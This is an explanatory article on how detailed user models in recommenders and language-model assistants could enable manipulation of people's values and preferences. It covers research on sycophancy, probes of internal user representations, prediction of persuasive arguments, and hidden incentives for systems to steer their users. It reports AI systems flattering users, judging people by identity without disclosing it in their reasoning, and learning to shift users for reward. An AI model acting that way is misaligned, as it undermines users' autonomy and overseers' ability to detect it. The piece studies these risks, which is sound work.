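# Detailed models of users as a means of changing people's values and preferences

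## What is a model of a user, and when does influence become manipulation?

A user model is whatever a computer system stores or computes about one person that helps it predict that person's responses. Recommender systems, the programs that select what appears in a news feed or a video app, build user models from clicks and viewing times. Assistants based on language models (programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it) build them from conversations. Companies do this because it makes their products more useful and gets people to use them more. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy have asked whether the same models also let a system, or whoever runs it, change what people believe, want and care about. Some have proposed building AI that does not model people at all.

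Suppose a nurse named Ruth has used the same assistant for eight months. She has asked it about shift patterns, a quarrel with her sister, her father's heart condition and a training course she considered but never applied for. Now a hospital in another city offers her a job, and she asks the assistant whether to accept.

Ruth is invented, but her situation is ordinary. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can draw on. The software selects which of this material is relevant to an answer, and its newer version continually updates a summary of the user. Ruth could read and correct such a summary, though it may omit things the system still uses. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a mock-up that Google published for a tool that moves memories from one assistant to another. The transferred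 text is labelled "a durable synthesis" of one person's stored memories. Gaertner points out that software, rather than a person, wrote this text. It is based on passing remarks, and much of it records what a system inferred from them.

Ruth's summary is a user model in plain sentences, but a recommender's user model is more often a list of numbers. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector u and each item of content as a vector x of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the item's value to the user. If Ruth's entries for hiking and celebrity news are 2 and −1, a video that scores 1 on hiking and 0.5 on celebrity news is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to her. Nobody observes u directly, so a system has to estimate it from her choices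 among the items on offer. A user model can also exist only as an internal state of a language model, with no file that Ruth could open.

If Ruth switches the memory off, the assistant still has a general ability, learned in training, to represent how people think, feel and choose. That ability is called human modeling, and a user model applies it to one person. Personalization means adapting output to a user model. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* covers a narrower practice, fitting a persuasive message to one individual's preferences, needs and motivations, but personalization can slant an answer even when nobody intends to persuade. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to test how readily language models agree with their users. Memory profiles were associated with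 the largest increases in over-agreement, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study measured the models' answers, not the effects on users' thinking, but it suggests that Ruth's assistant may favour the views she already leans towards.

An answer to her question could change her beliefs, her preferences or her values. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that rents in the other city have fallen. A preference is what she would choose now, to go or to stay. A value is something she cares about across many choices, such as living close to her parents. These can change separately. If the assistant tells her that rents have risen, her belief changes, but she may still want to go. If it dwells on how bored she sounded in March, she may come to prefer going, although she has learned no new fact and cares about her parents as much as before. And if the assistant has treated ambition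 as the measure of a good life over eight months of conversation, she may come to care less about being close to family, both in this decision and in later ones.

Experiments rarely measure beliefs and preferences separately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, asked people to rate their "belief" about a topic on a scale from 0 to 100. On a question of public policy, that rating probably reflects both what a person thinks is true and what they want done.

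### Persuasion and manipulation

All three of those changes could come about honestly; a friend who looked up the rents, for example, would change Ruth's belief too. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as one form of influence, alongside coercion and exploitation, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes rational persuasion more simply, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. An assistant that shows Ruth the pay scales of both hospitals is persuading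 her rationally. If it brings up the quarrel with her sister every time she hesitates, because she decides faster when upset, it is manipulating her.

Many definitions of manipulation also include secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) centers on the pursuit of an undisclosed objective. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* reports the standard objection that clear cases of manipulation often happen in the open. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* support this objection. They include guilt trips and emotional blackmail, and a friend who threatens to sulk does so openly. Manipulation is at its core influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning,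 and secrecy is better treated as a common sign of it than as part of its meaning.

On this account, whether influence counts as manipulation does not depend on its results. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to someone's capacity to decide, from outcome harm, which is damage that follows from the decision. Even honest advice about diet can cause outcome harm if it leads to an eating disorder. The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues note, Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Their own experiments, with 10,101 participants, measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much it influenced people. The first did not consistently predict the second, so a count of tactics in transcripts is a poor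 guide to effects.

Real conversations also mix the two kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites medical evidence for exercise and shames a client about their body in the same session.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the assistant's operator earns a fee whenever a user takes a job through a partner agency. The assistant could tell Ruth a dozen true things about the post. It tells her the four that, based on her profile, are likely to persuade her. She can check each one, but the assistant omits that a third of the ward's staff left last year.

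Personalization alone does not make influence manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues find "little inherent process harm" in it, and suggest that fitting reasons to the listener can even be a responsibility. For example, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for rest that apply to people with that history. But they also hold that personalization makes manipulative strategies more effective, since fearmongering works better on a person prone to anxiety. They count cherry-picking as one way to distort a choice.

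The agency's pitch differs from good advice in how the assistant chooses its reasons. Choosing reasons that bear on Ruth's goals helps her think. If the assistant instead chooses them for their predicted effect on her and withholds awkward facts, it exploits her fair assumption that she is hearing a representative sample. Even if she checks every argument, she can't see how the assistant chose them. So true arguments become manipulative when the assistant selects them for effect rather than relevance and leaves out material that would have mattered to her. This is hard to police because the transcript alone will often look the same either way.

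The other case is a feed that nobody designed to persuade. Engineers may train a feed by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts to get more reward. In a feed, the reward usually represents engagement, such as a click. The program's policy is the rule that links what it has observed to what it shows next. The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the rewards. Myopic training has a horizon of one, so only the immediate click counts. Long-horizon training maximizes a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where H is the horizon, so a video that brings no reward today can still increase the total if it makes Ruth easier to engage next month.

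Suppose Ruth's interests drift towards celebrity news, and celebrity news keeps her clicking. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change, where a system's outputs alter its own future inputs, auto-induced distributional shift. It is hard to call this manipulation on accounts that require an intention, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether such words apply at all when no human intends the influence. In 2023, Micah Carroll and co-authors identified four aspects of manipulation to examine: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Their definition avoids the problem of machine intentions by counting a system as manipulative when it behaves as though it were deliberately and secretly following an incentive to change a person. The question is then whether the feed would still show Ruth these videos if changing her brought in no extra reward.

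*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines part of this precisely. A policy influences a person if their preferences evolve differently under it than under a policy of doing nothing. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best satisfies the objective influences the person. Practically any feed influences people in the first sense, so influence alone isn't necessarily wrong. Whether there is an incentive depends on the reward and the horizon. A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety, because clickbait gets immediate clicks even as it reduces trust. Ruth's feed is manipulative only if its influence also bypasses or exploits her reasoning.

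### Why a changed preference is hard to judge

No one can check Ruth's wish to live in the other city by looking something up, as they could with the rents there. Even if the assistant produced that wish, she may now be glad to have it.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for how satisfied she is later, and easing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she endorses what happened, though she might have found it horrifying at the start.

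Their example of Bob illustrates the conflict with numbers. A system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, each further exposure at +100. If training adds up his ratings as he gives them, the running total after one, two and three steps is −100, 0 and +100, so any horizon longer than two steps favors converting him. No policy is best by both his original and his later preferences, because he at first wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories and later wants it always to. We can't tell from the numbers which preferences are right, since the same mathematical structure can also describe influence that looks welcome. If the system instead exposed Bob to difficult music that he learned to love, few people would object.

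Following a user's original preferences is not always safe. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial wishes may keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would later have questioned. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and every one either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. In some settings, the only behavior a cautious rule allowed was doing nothing.

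Another approach is to ask how a person's preferences would have changed without the system. In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues approximated this with a feed of random items and treated large departures from the resulting drift as grounds for a closer look. Ordinary engagement figures cannot detect these departures, because a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still perform well as long as the person stayed engaged. But a large departure is only a warning sign of manipulation, since a good teacher can cause one too.

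Changes in values are even harder to judge, because people use their values to judge them. If Ruth now cares less about living near her parents, she will assess that change by standards it has already altered. There may be no answer to whether her new priorities are better than the old ones. It is easier to determine whether she reached them through reasons she could inspect, so the distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters most where the outcome is hardest to judge. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

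### The argument for risk, and the units that test it

The case for worrying about detailed user models in particular, as opposed to persuasive machines in general, needs four premises:

1. The system has an accurate model of the person.
2. That model adds power to influence the person, beyond what human modeling alone would give.
3. Training, or an operator, rewards the use of that power.
4. The effects last.

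The argument depends most on the premise about added power. If an assistant can influence a stranger as much as it can influence Ruth, it may still be dangerous, but deleting her profile would do little to protect her. Akbulut and colleagues describe the findings on personalization as conflicting. The premise about reward matters because a system could be able to manipulate Ruth and never do so, if nothing in its training or instructions favored it. Durability matters more for some harms than for others. An influence that fades within a week can still decide a purchase or a vote, but it has hardly changed what a person cares about. Simon adds an obstacle that the four premises leave out, which is getting someone's attention, though an assistant that Ruth consults every evening already has hers.

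Studies of these questions report effect sizes. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 40% of one group and 44% of another accept a job, the effect is 4 percentage points, although the relative increase is 10%. Studies that use a scale from 0 to 100 report points on that scale. In a trial that Simon describes, more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their attitudes shifted by about 10 points on average compared with a control group.

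A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the control group to above about 66% of it.

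The figure depends on the choice of control group. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, control participants read information cards that already favored one option, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information, not their combined effect. An average also doesn't show how much each person moved. A mean shift of 10 points could come from everyone moving 10 points, or from one person in five moving 50 while the rest don't move. In the second case, a user model could help a manipulator find that one person in five, even if tailoring the message added nothing.

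## What do AI systems learn about individual users?

The argument that detailed user models pose a risk assumes that the models are accurate. Their accuracy depends partly on their form, which can be a recommender's vector, a written profile or an internal state of a language model.

### Vectors fitted to clicks

A recommender starts with a rough guess at Ruth's vector and corrects that guess when she does something it did not predict. In the earlier example, her entries were 2 for hiking and −1 for celebrity news, so a video with 1 for hiking and 0.5 for celebrity news scored 1.5 for her. A common formula for turning a score s into the probability of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives 82% here.

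Suppose Ruth scrolls past the video. The system predicted a click with probability 0.82 and the outcome was 0, so it moves her vector away from the video's in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.5, it subtracts 0.5 × 0.82 × (1, 0.5), or about (0.41, 0.20). Her new vector is (1.59, −1.20), the video's score falls to 0.99, and the predicted chance of a click falls to 73%. The system adjusts her vector again after every later click or skip, without asking her anything.

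The labels in this example are only for illustration. Real systems usually learn the items' vectors from all users' clicks at the same time, so two videos can end up with similar vectors because the same people watched them. The entries in these vectors are unlabeled, and an engineer who looked at Ruth's vector could not easily tell which entries, if any, represented hiking.

Large platforms use richer records than clicks on videos. The social network X runs a person's features and past engagement through a neural network to produce a vector, does the same for posts, and retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the person's. According to the published code, *x algorithm*, the system also loads the topics a person follows, their IP address, their mutual follows and what it has already shown them. Meta has hundreds of models for ranking advertisements, and learning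 a separate representation of users for each model was impractical. *Scaling User Modeling* (2023) describes the framework the company built instead.

A vector fitted to one kind of behavior can also predict other things about a person. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed this with Facebook Likes in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they took a table of 55,000 possible Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had clicked, and compressed it to 100 numbers per person. Given a Democrat and a Republican, a system using these numbers could identify which was which 85% of the time. The figure was 88% for gay and straight men, and 95% for African Americans and white Americans. Picking out the members of a small group from a whole population is harder.

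In 2015, two of the same researchers and Wu Youyou compared computers with human judges, using 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. Predictions from Facebook Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgments. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Later evidence showed weaker correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One put the correlation between digital traces and personality at 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait, and the other at about 0.3 on average. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.43 for income predictions based on the Likes and status updates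 of 2,623 Americans.

A correlation of 0.4 between predicted and actual trait scores is very useful to an advertiser with millions of customers, but much less useful for understanding one person. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, someone the system rates above average in extraversion is actually above average about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Profiles written into the prompt

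Text can reveal more than clicks, and people write a great deal of it to assistants. In 2023 Robin Staab and co-authors showed that language models could infer private attributes of writers from ordinary text. The clues need not look personal. A question about holiday plans may be enough for ChatGPT to infer someone's income, as Monteiro, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*

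The simplest way to keep such information for later use is to add a description of the user to the assistant's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. This leaves the language model unchanged. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built two versions of this method for a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. In one version, people first filled in a long survey about their personality, habits and life events, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the answers as a plain-language description. A high score on a scale called "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges", and 4 out of 5 on another item became "often stays on task". In the other version, software summarized all of a participant's earlier conversations at the end of each day and put the summary into the next day's prompt.

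Both methods lose information. The survey method relies on what people chose to report about themselves, and it turns numbers into phrases that a model may interpret as stronger or weaker than the person meant. The memory method depends on what came up in conversation and what the summarizing software kept. If Ruth mostly talks to her assistant after bad shifts, the assistant may describe her as an unhappy person.

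A very short profile can be enough for a model to recall facts about a user if its training data included information about that person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the user's account e-mail address into the prompt and can add memory files. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Claude with 280 different user identities in this way. When the prompt contained a name and a professional background, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific public achievements of 61–71% of the famous users.

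They then gave Claude tasks in which the user's identity should have made no difference, such as grading another answer. The average differences between prominent people in AI and the general public were small. Claude's confidence that it could solve a hard problem, for instance, differed by about 1.5 percentage points. The differences were much larger for some individuals. When requests were borderline, Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 points less likely to express suspicion of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than of an average member of the public, and 14 points more likely to express suspicion of the linguist Emily Bender. Its reasoning mentioned who the user was in under 1% of trials, so someone who read only the reasoning would almost never have noticed the effect. Ruth is not famous, so the model has only the information about her in the file and the conversation.

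### Representations inside a language model

A model can also adapt to a person without keeping a file on them. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro. If the person mentions the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, it assumes a Japanese context.

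Researchers use linear probes to find where a model holds such an inference. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe for education, for example, a researcher collects conversations with users whose education is known, runs them through the model and saves the activations at the last word. The researcher then fits a weight to each activation, plus one constant, so that the weighted sum is high for users with a degree and low for the others. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model.

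The fitted probe can then estimate whether the user in a new conversation has a degree. Suppose there were only three activations, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.9, with weights 1, −0.5 and 2 and a constant of −1. The sum is 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.8, which the formula from the recommender example converts to an 86% probability that the user has a degree. Real probes use thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

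In 2024 Yida Chen and co-authors fitted probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status to Llama-2-Chat, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The probes were 94–98% accurate. The researchers also built a dashboard that showed people the readings and let them change what the model had inferred. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper on several downloadable models, Chen, Wu and colleagues again found directions in the activations for the same four attributes.

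A probe's high accuracy does not prove that the model has worked out anything about its user, because the words of the conversation may reveal the answer. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training a simple text classifier on the conversations from the 2024 study. The classifier counted short sequences in the text and had no access to Llama's activations, yet it was 92–98% accurate, and the accuracy of all the published probes for reading attributes fell within its margin of error.

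Garg recommends judging a probe by how much it improves on simple text features. If those features predict an attribute with 60% accuracy and perfect accuracy is possible, a probe that reaches 90% achieves 30 of the 40 possible points of improvement, or 75%. In the 2024 conversations, there was almost no room to improve on text features. Language models wrote the conversations by playing users with set attributes, and the text was meant to reveal those attributes. The published accuracies therefore don't establish whether there is an internal user model.

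Better evidence comes from changing the model's representation of the user and checking whether its answers change too. Holmov, Huang and colleagues did this with three small models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), using about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. After each conversation or prompt, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, from gender to trust in AI. They treated the probabilities it gave to the answers as its belief about that user.

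They then compressed the activations, h, to a vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah, and added Bv to the activations of a second copy of the model, which had not received the conversation. They trained only the matrices A and B, to make the second copy's answers as close as possible to the first's. Since the second copy had no other information about the conversation, v had to contain the information needed to answer.

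Editing v changed the model's answers. The team computed the average v for different groups, such as users the model classified as men and users it classified as women, and shifted the activations from one average towards the other. In Meta's Llama 3.1, these edits flipped 78% of answers about the targeted attribute, while random changes of the same size flipped 13%. The targeted edits could also change the protagonist of a story or the choice of a film. But they also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes, so the model's inferences about a person's different attributes are not cleanly separated.

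Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial cues work badly on natural conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) had trained probes on introductions that contained stereotyped details about the user. Probes built in a similar way had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on artificial examples and about 0.4 on natural conversations. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7 on them. Tests that use introductions such as "Hi! I'm a retired teacher" are therefore a poor guide to what a model infers from months of ordinary questions, such as questions about shift patterns.

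The vectors these models used to represent different users were very similar. Only about 20% of a typical vector was specific to the individual. The rest described a default user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, although the models had high confidence only in the last of these traits.

These scores measure agreement with the model's own answers, and the model may be wrong about the person. Choi and colleagues checked guesses about gender against what participants had reported in PRISM, a collection of real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 56% of the time when asked directly, and a second model, trained to read the first one's activations, was right 61% of the time. The second model's readings matched the gender revealed in the Llama model's Wikipedia-style biographies of users more often, 73% of the time. So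 the activations contained a guess that shaped the Llama model's output but was often wrong.

Accuracy also depends on which people a test compares. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) compared users aged 18–24 with users aged 55 and over for one set of probes on PRISM. A probe could separate these groups well and still be no use for estimating a 40-year-old's age. On the other hand, most of this work uses models far smaller than the leading assistants, and a single conversation contains much less about a person than eight months of conversations.

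### Predicting what will change someone's mind

A manipulator who knows a person's age or income still doesn't know which argument will work on them. *Language Models Model Us* argues that sustained deception requires a good model of what the listener believes, because listeners stop trusting a speaker who makes unbelievable claims. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's past writing helps to predict which arguments will change their view.

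Their data come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers collected 1,676 posts by 1,326 people, each of whom had written at least 15 earlier posts or comments somewhere on Reddit. Every post had at least one comment that earned a delta and one that did not.

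The system works in four steps. First, a language model writes a question about a post's author that the post doesn't answer. For a post on healthcare policy, the question might be whether the author puts individual autonomy above collective benefit. Search software then finds the five items in the author's history that best match the question, and another model summarizes them as a short profile. Finally, a model called the predictor takes the profile, the post and a comment, and gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether the comment would change the author's mind.

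Nobody knows what the ideal profile of a Reddit user looks like, so the researchers judged profiles by whether they led to correct predictions. They generated 16 candidate profiles from the same records and trained the profile writer to produce more like the ones that did. They trained the question writer in a similar way, by rewarding questions that retrieved useful records.

The table compares the result with simpler methods on three predictors. AUC, the pairwise measure from the Facebook study, is here the chance that the predictor ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one. Guessing would score 0.5.

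| What the predictor knew about the author | Llama 3.3 70B: F1 / AUC | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 / AUC | GPT-4o mini: F1 / AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the post | 0.33 / 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.64 |
| Summaries of records found by keyword | 0.31 / 0.63 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.08 / 0.62 |
| Summary of the whole history, updated record by record | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.63 |
| Summary of the whole history, built from partial summaries | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.32 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.62 |
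| Retrieved records without a profile | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.54 | 0.13 / 0.63 |
| Trained profile | 0.47 / 0.68 | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.28 / 0.63 |

On the largest model, the profile raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47 but AUC only from 0.65 to 0.68, which means it improved the ranking of a random pair of comments in about 3 cases out of 100. F1 depends on how readily a predictor outputs yes, while AUC depends only on how it ranks the comments. A predictor that outputs yes too rarely can improve its F1 by doing so more often, without getting any better at matching arguments to people. Something like this probably happened with GPT-4o mini, whose F1 rose while its AUC fell slightly.

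More data about a person did not reliably help. The largest model's F1 score was 0.37 when it received an author's latest 10 records in full, and 0.26 when it received the latest 500. With profiles that listed only demographic traits, the same model scored about 0.38, well below its score with the trained profile. It still reached 0.43 when the trained profile writer summarized records chosen at random, so the gain came more from how the system described a person than from which records it found.

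Park and colleagues sorted the profiles' contents into five groups: values, emotions, ways of thinking, personality, and interests and knowledge. The useful traits varied with the subject, and none of the five groups helped consistently. More detail about how an author reasons was associated with better predictions for posts that made political evaluations, but with worse ones for posts that evaluated social or moral questions. Trained profiles did not help the smallest predictor on political posts, perhaps because group loyalties matter more there than individual character. A general-purpose profile of Ruth might therefore be a poor guide to which arguments about the job would persuade her.

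The patterns also changed with the predictor. When the researchers ranked each author's records by usefulness to each predictor, any two predictors shared an average of only about 1.25 of their top five, and their full rankings were almost unrelated. If the records revealed stable facts about what persuades a person, the predictors should have agreed more. The system probably learned, in part, how to write for a particular predictor. All three predictors date from 2024, and stronger ones may make better use of the same histories.

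Predicting what persuades someone is also different from persuading them. The commenters wrote without seeing any profile, and nobody used a profile to choose which arguments a person received. The posters had invited disagreement, and the researchers kept only posts where some comment had succeeded, so the results may not carry over to people who never asked for a debate. An operator could use such a predictor to choose among 20 drafts of a message to Ruth, but knowing her would help only if the best draft for her differed from the best draft for most people. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive tailored or untailored messages and compare the effects, as trials of personalized persuasion do.

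## Why would a system built to predict people learn to change them?

Even an accurate profile of Ruth is harmless if neither training nor an operator rewards using it against her. But training a system only to predict her can still reward it for changing her. Suppose engineers score her news feed only on how often it correctly predicts which article she will click. The score can rise because the predictions improve, or because Ruth becomes easier to predict, for instance if months of celebrity news leave her clicking on little else.

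Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two routes learning and steering, and they separate them with a formula. Write φ for the model now in use, θ for a proposed replacement, and D(θ) for how people behave once θ is running. The replacement's error after its release is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the brackets is the replacement's error on people as they behave today, and learning reduces it. The bracketed difference is the change in error that results from people changing. Suppose the present model mispredicts 30% of clicks. The replacement would mispredict 28% of clicks by today's users, but some months after its release it mispredicts only 20%. Learning accounts for 2 points of the improvement and steering for 8, though a chart of accuracy would show a single gain of 10 points.

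A system can change people without being rewarded for it. Companies usually deal with changing behavior by retraining on fresh data. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles at a stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model. At that point, the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data no longer contradicts the model. Good results on existing users can therefore be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a worst case in which the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

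### Shifts and incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated when training leads a system to steer the data it later receives. Distributional shift is a change over time in the data a system receives. If a crash predictor is trained only on summer data, winter roads bring a shift that the predictor did not cause. Auto-induced distributional shift comes from the system's own outputs. It can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so changes its own future data by preventing collisions, which is its purpose.

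On a news site, the shift can take two forms. Covariate shift changes who the users are, or P(x), the probability that a visitor is of type x. Inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, which may make the recommender more accurate even though nobody's preferences have changed. Concept shift changes what a given user wants, or P(y|x), the probability that a user of type x clicks on article y. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the illusory truth effect, in which seeing a false story once makes people more inclined to believe it later, and so presumably more interested in stories like it.

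Krueger and colleagues describe incentives at three stages:

- An incentive is present if the behavior would improve the system's score.
- It is revealed if the learning algorithm, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance.
- It is pursued if the trained system actually behaves that way.

A hidden incentive is one that is present but not revealed. For example, a program could score better by memorizing the answers to its final test, but engineers normally keep that test out of the training data. In Ruth's feed, an incentive to make her predictable is present whenever predictable readers raise the score, but it stays hidden if training only compares each prediction with the click that follows. A system may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because learning which articles would change Ruth is too hard. A weak system that leaves its users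 alone is therefore poor evidence about what a stronger one would do after the same training.

Hiding the incentive to change people also differs from rewarding a system for keeping them as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

### Two tests with a hidden payoff

Krueger and colleagues built two tasks simple enough that a system would almost certainly pursue a revealed incentive. They called these tasks unit tests, a programmers' term for small checks on one part of a program.

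In the prediction test, the system guesses two random numbers, A and B, at every step. It receives no information about them, and both average 0. The variance of B, its average squared distance from 0, is always 1. The variance of A is normally σ², but if the previous guess for B was above 0.5, A is exactly 0. Training reduces the system's loss, which is its squared error.

At any single step, the best guess is 0 for both numbers, since guessing c instead adds c² to the expected error. Guessing just above 0.5 for B raises the expected error on B from 1 to about 1.25, but it lowers the error on A at the next step from σ² to 0. The higher guess therefore reduces the total expected error whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. If σ² is 1, a system that always guesses 0 has a total expected error of 2 per step, and one that keeps its guess for B just above 0.5 has about 1.25.

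Ordinary training does not produce this trick. It adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, which always pulls the guess for B back towards 0. The calculation leaves out how that guess reduces the error on A one step later.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

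| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next, whatever the previous move was. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues used myopic training, which counts only the current reward, so an agent passes the test if it defects.

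Cooperation counts as the failure here because an agent that cooperates accepts less now to improve its own later circumstances. A feed would do the same if, to make Ruth more predictable next month, it showed her an article she was less likely to click today. With a standard myopic algorithm, the agents learned to defect.

### How selection reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method engineers use to tune settings such as how fast a system learns. It trains many copies of a system in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies the settings of every copy. This selection among copies is an outer loop, and each copy's own training is an inner loop.

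The loss and the rewards stayed the same, and selection used only each copy's result on the last step of the interval. Many systems still began to fail both tests. Failures became more common with larger populations, up to 1,000 learners, and with shorter intervals between selections.

An example with five agents and selection after every step helps to explain why. Defecting benefits an agent for only one step, after which the agent is among the worst performers. All five agents are cooperating and earning 0 when agent 1 switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, the most of any agent, so selection copies its policy onto agent 2. On the next step, agent 2 earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the previous step, but agent 1 now earns −1/2. Selection copies agent 2's policy onto agent 1, which changes nothing because both already defect. One step later, both earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn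 0, and selection starts replacing the defectors with cooperators.

The inner loop compares actions in the same circumstances, while selection compares whole agents, including the circumstances each has created for itself. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperators tend to look better even when selection is based on just one step. Krueger and colleagues thought that an outer loop might also produce cooperation more directly, by optimizing over a longer period. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

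Correlation between past and present moves could cause a failure even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But cooperation tends to follow cooperation and earn 0, while defection tends to follow defection and earn −1/2. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed close together, at about −0.07, and the agent cooperated most of the time. This result required a cooperative starting state and an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect.

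*Scheming AIs* (2023) cites both findings to argue that anyone relying on a system's indifference to later episodes should examine its training process in detail. Outer loops are common in practice. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that training can carry forward the instances of a model that earned rewards and drop the rest, and that customers do something similar when they give the next job to whichever instance completed the last one. By the same logic, a company that runs two versions of a feed for a month and keeps the more engaging one is selecting on effects over the whole month, even if each version was trained only to predict the next click.

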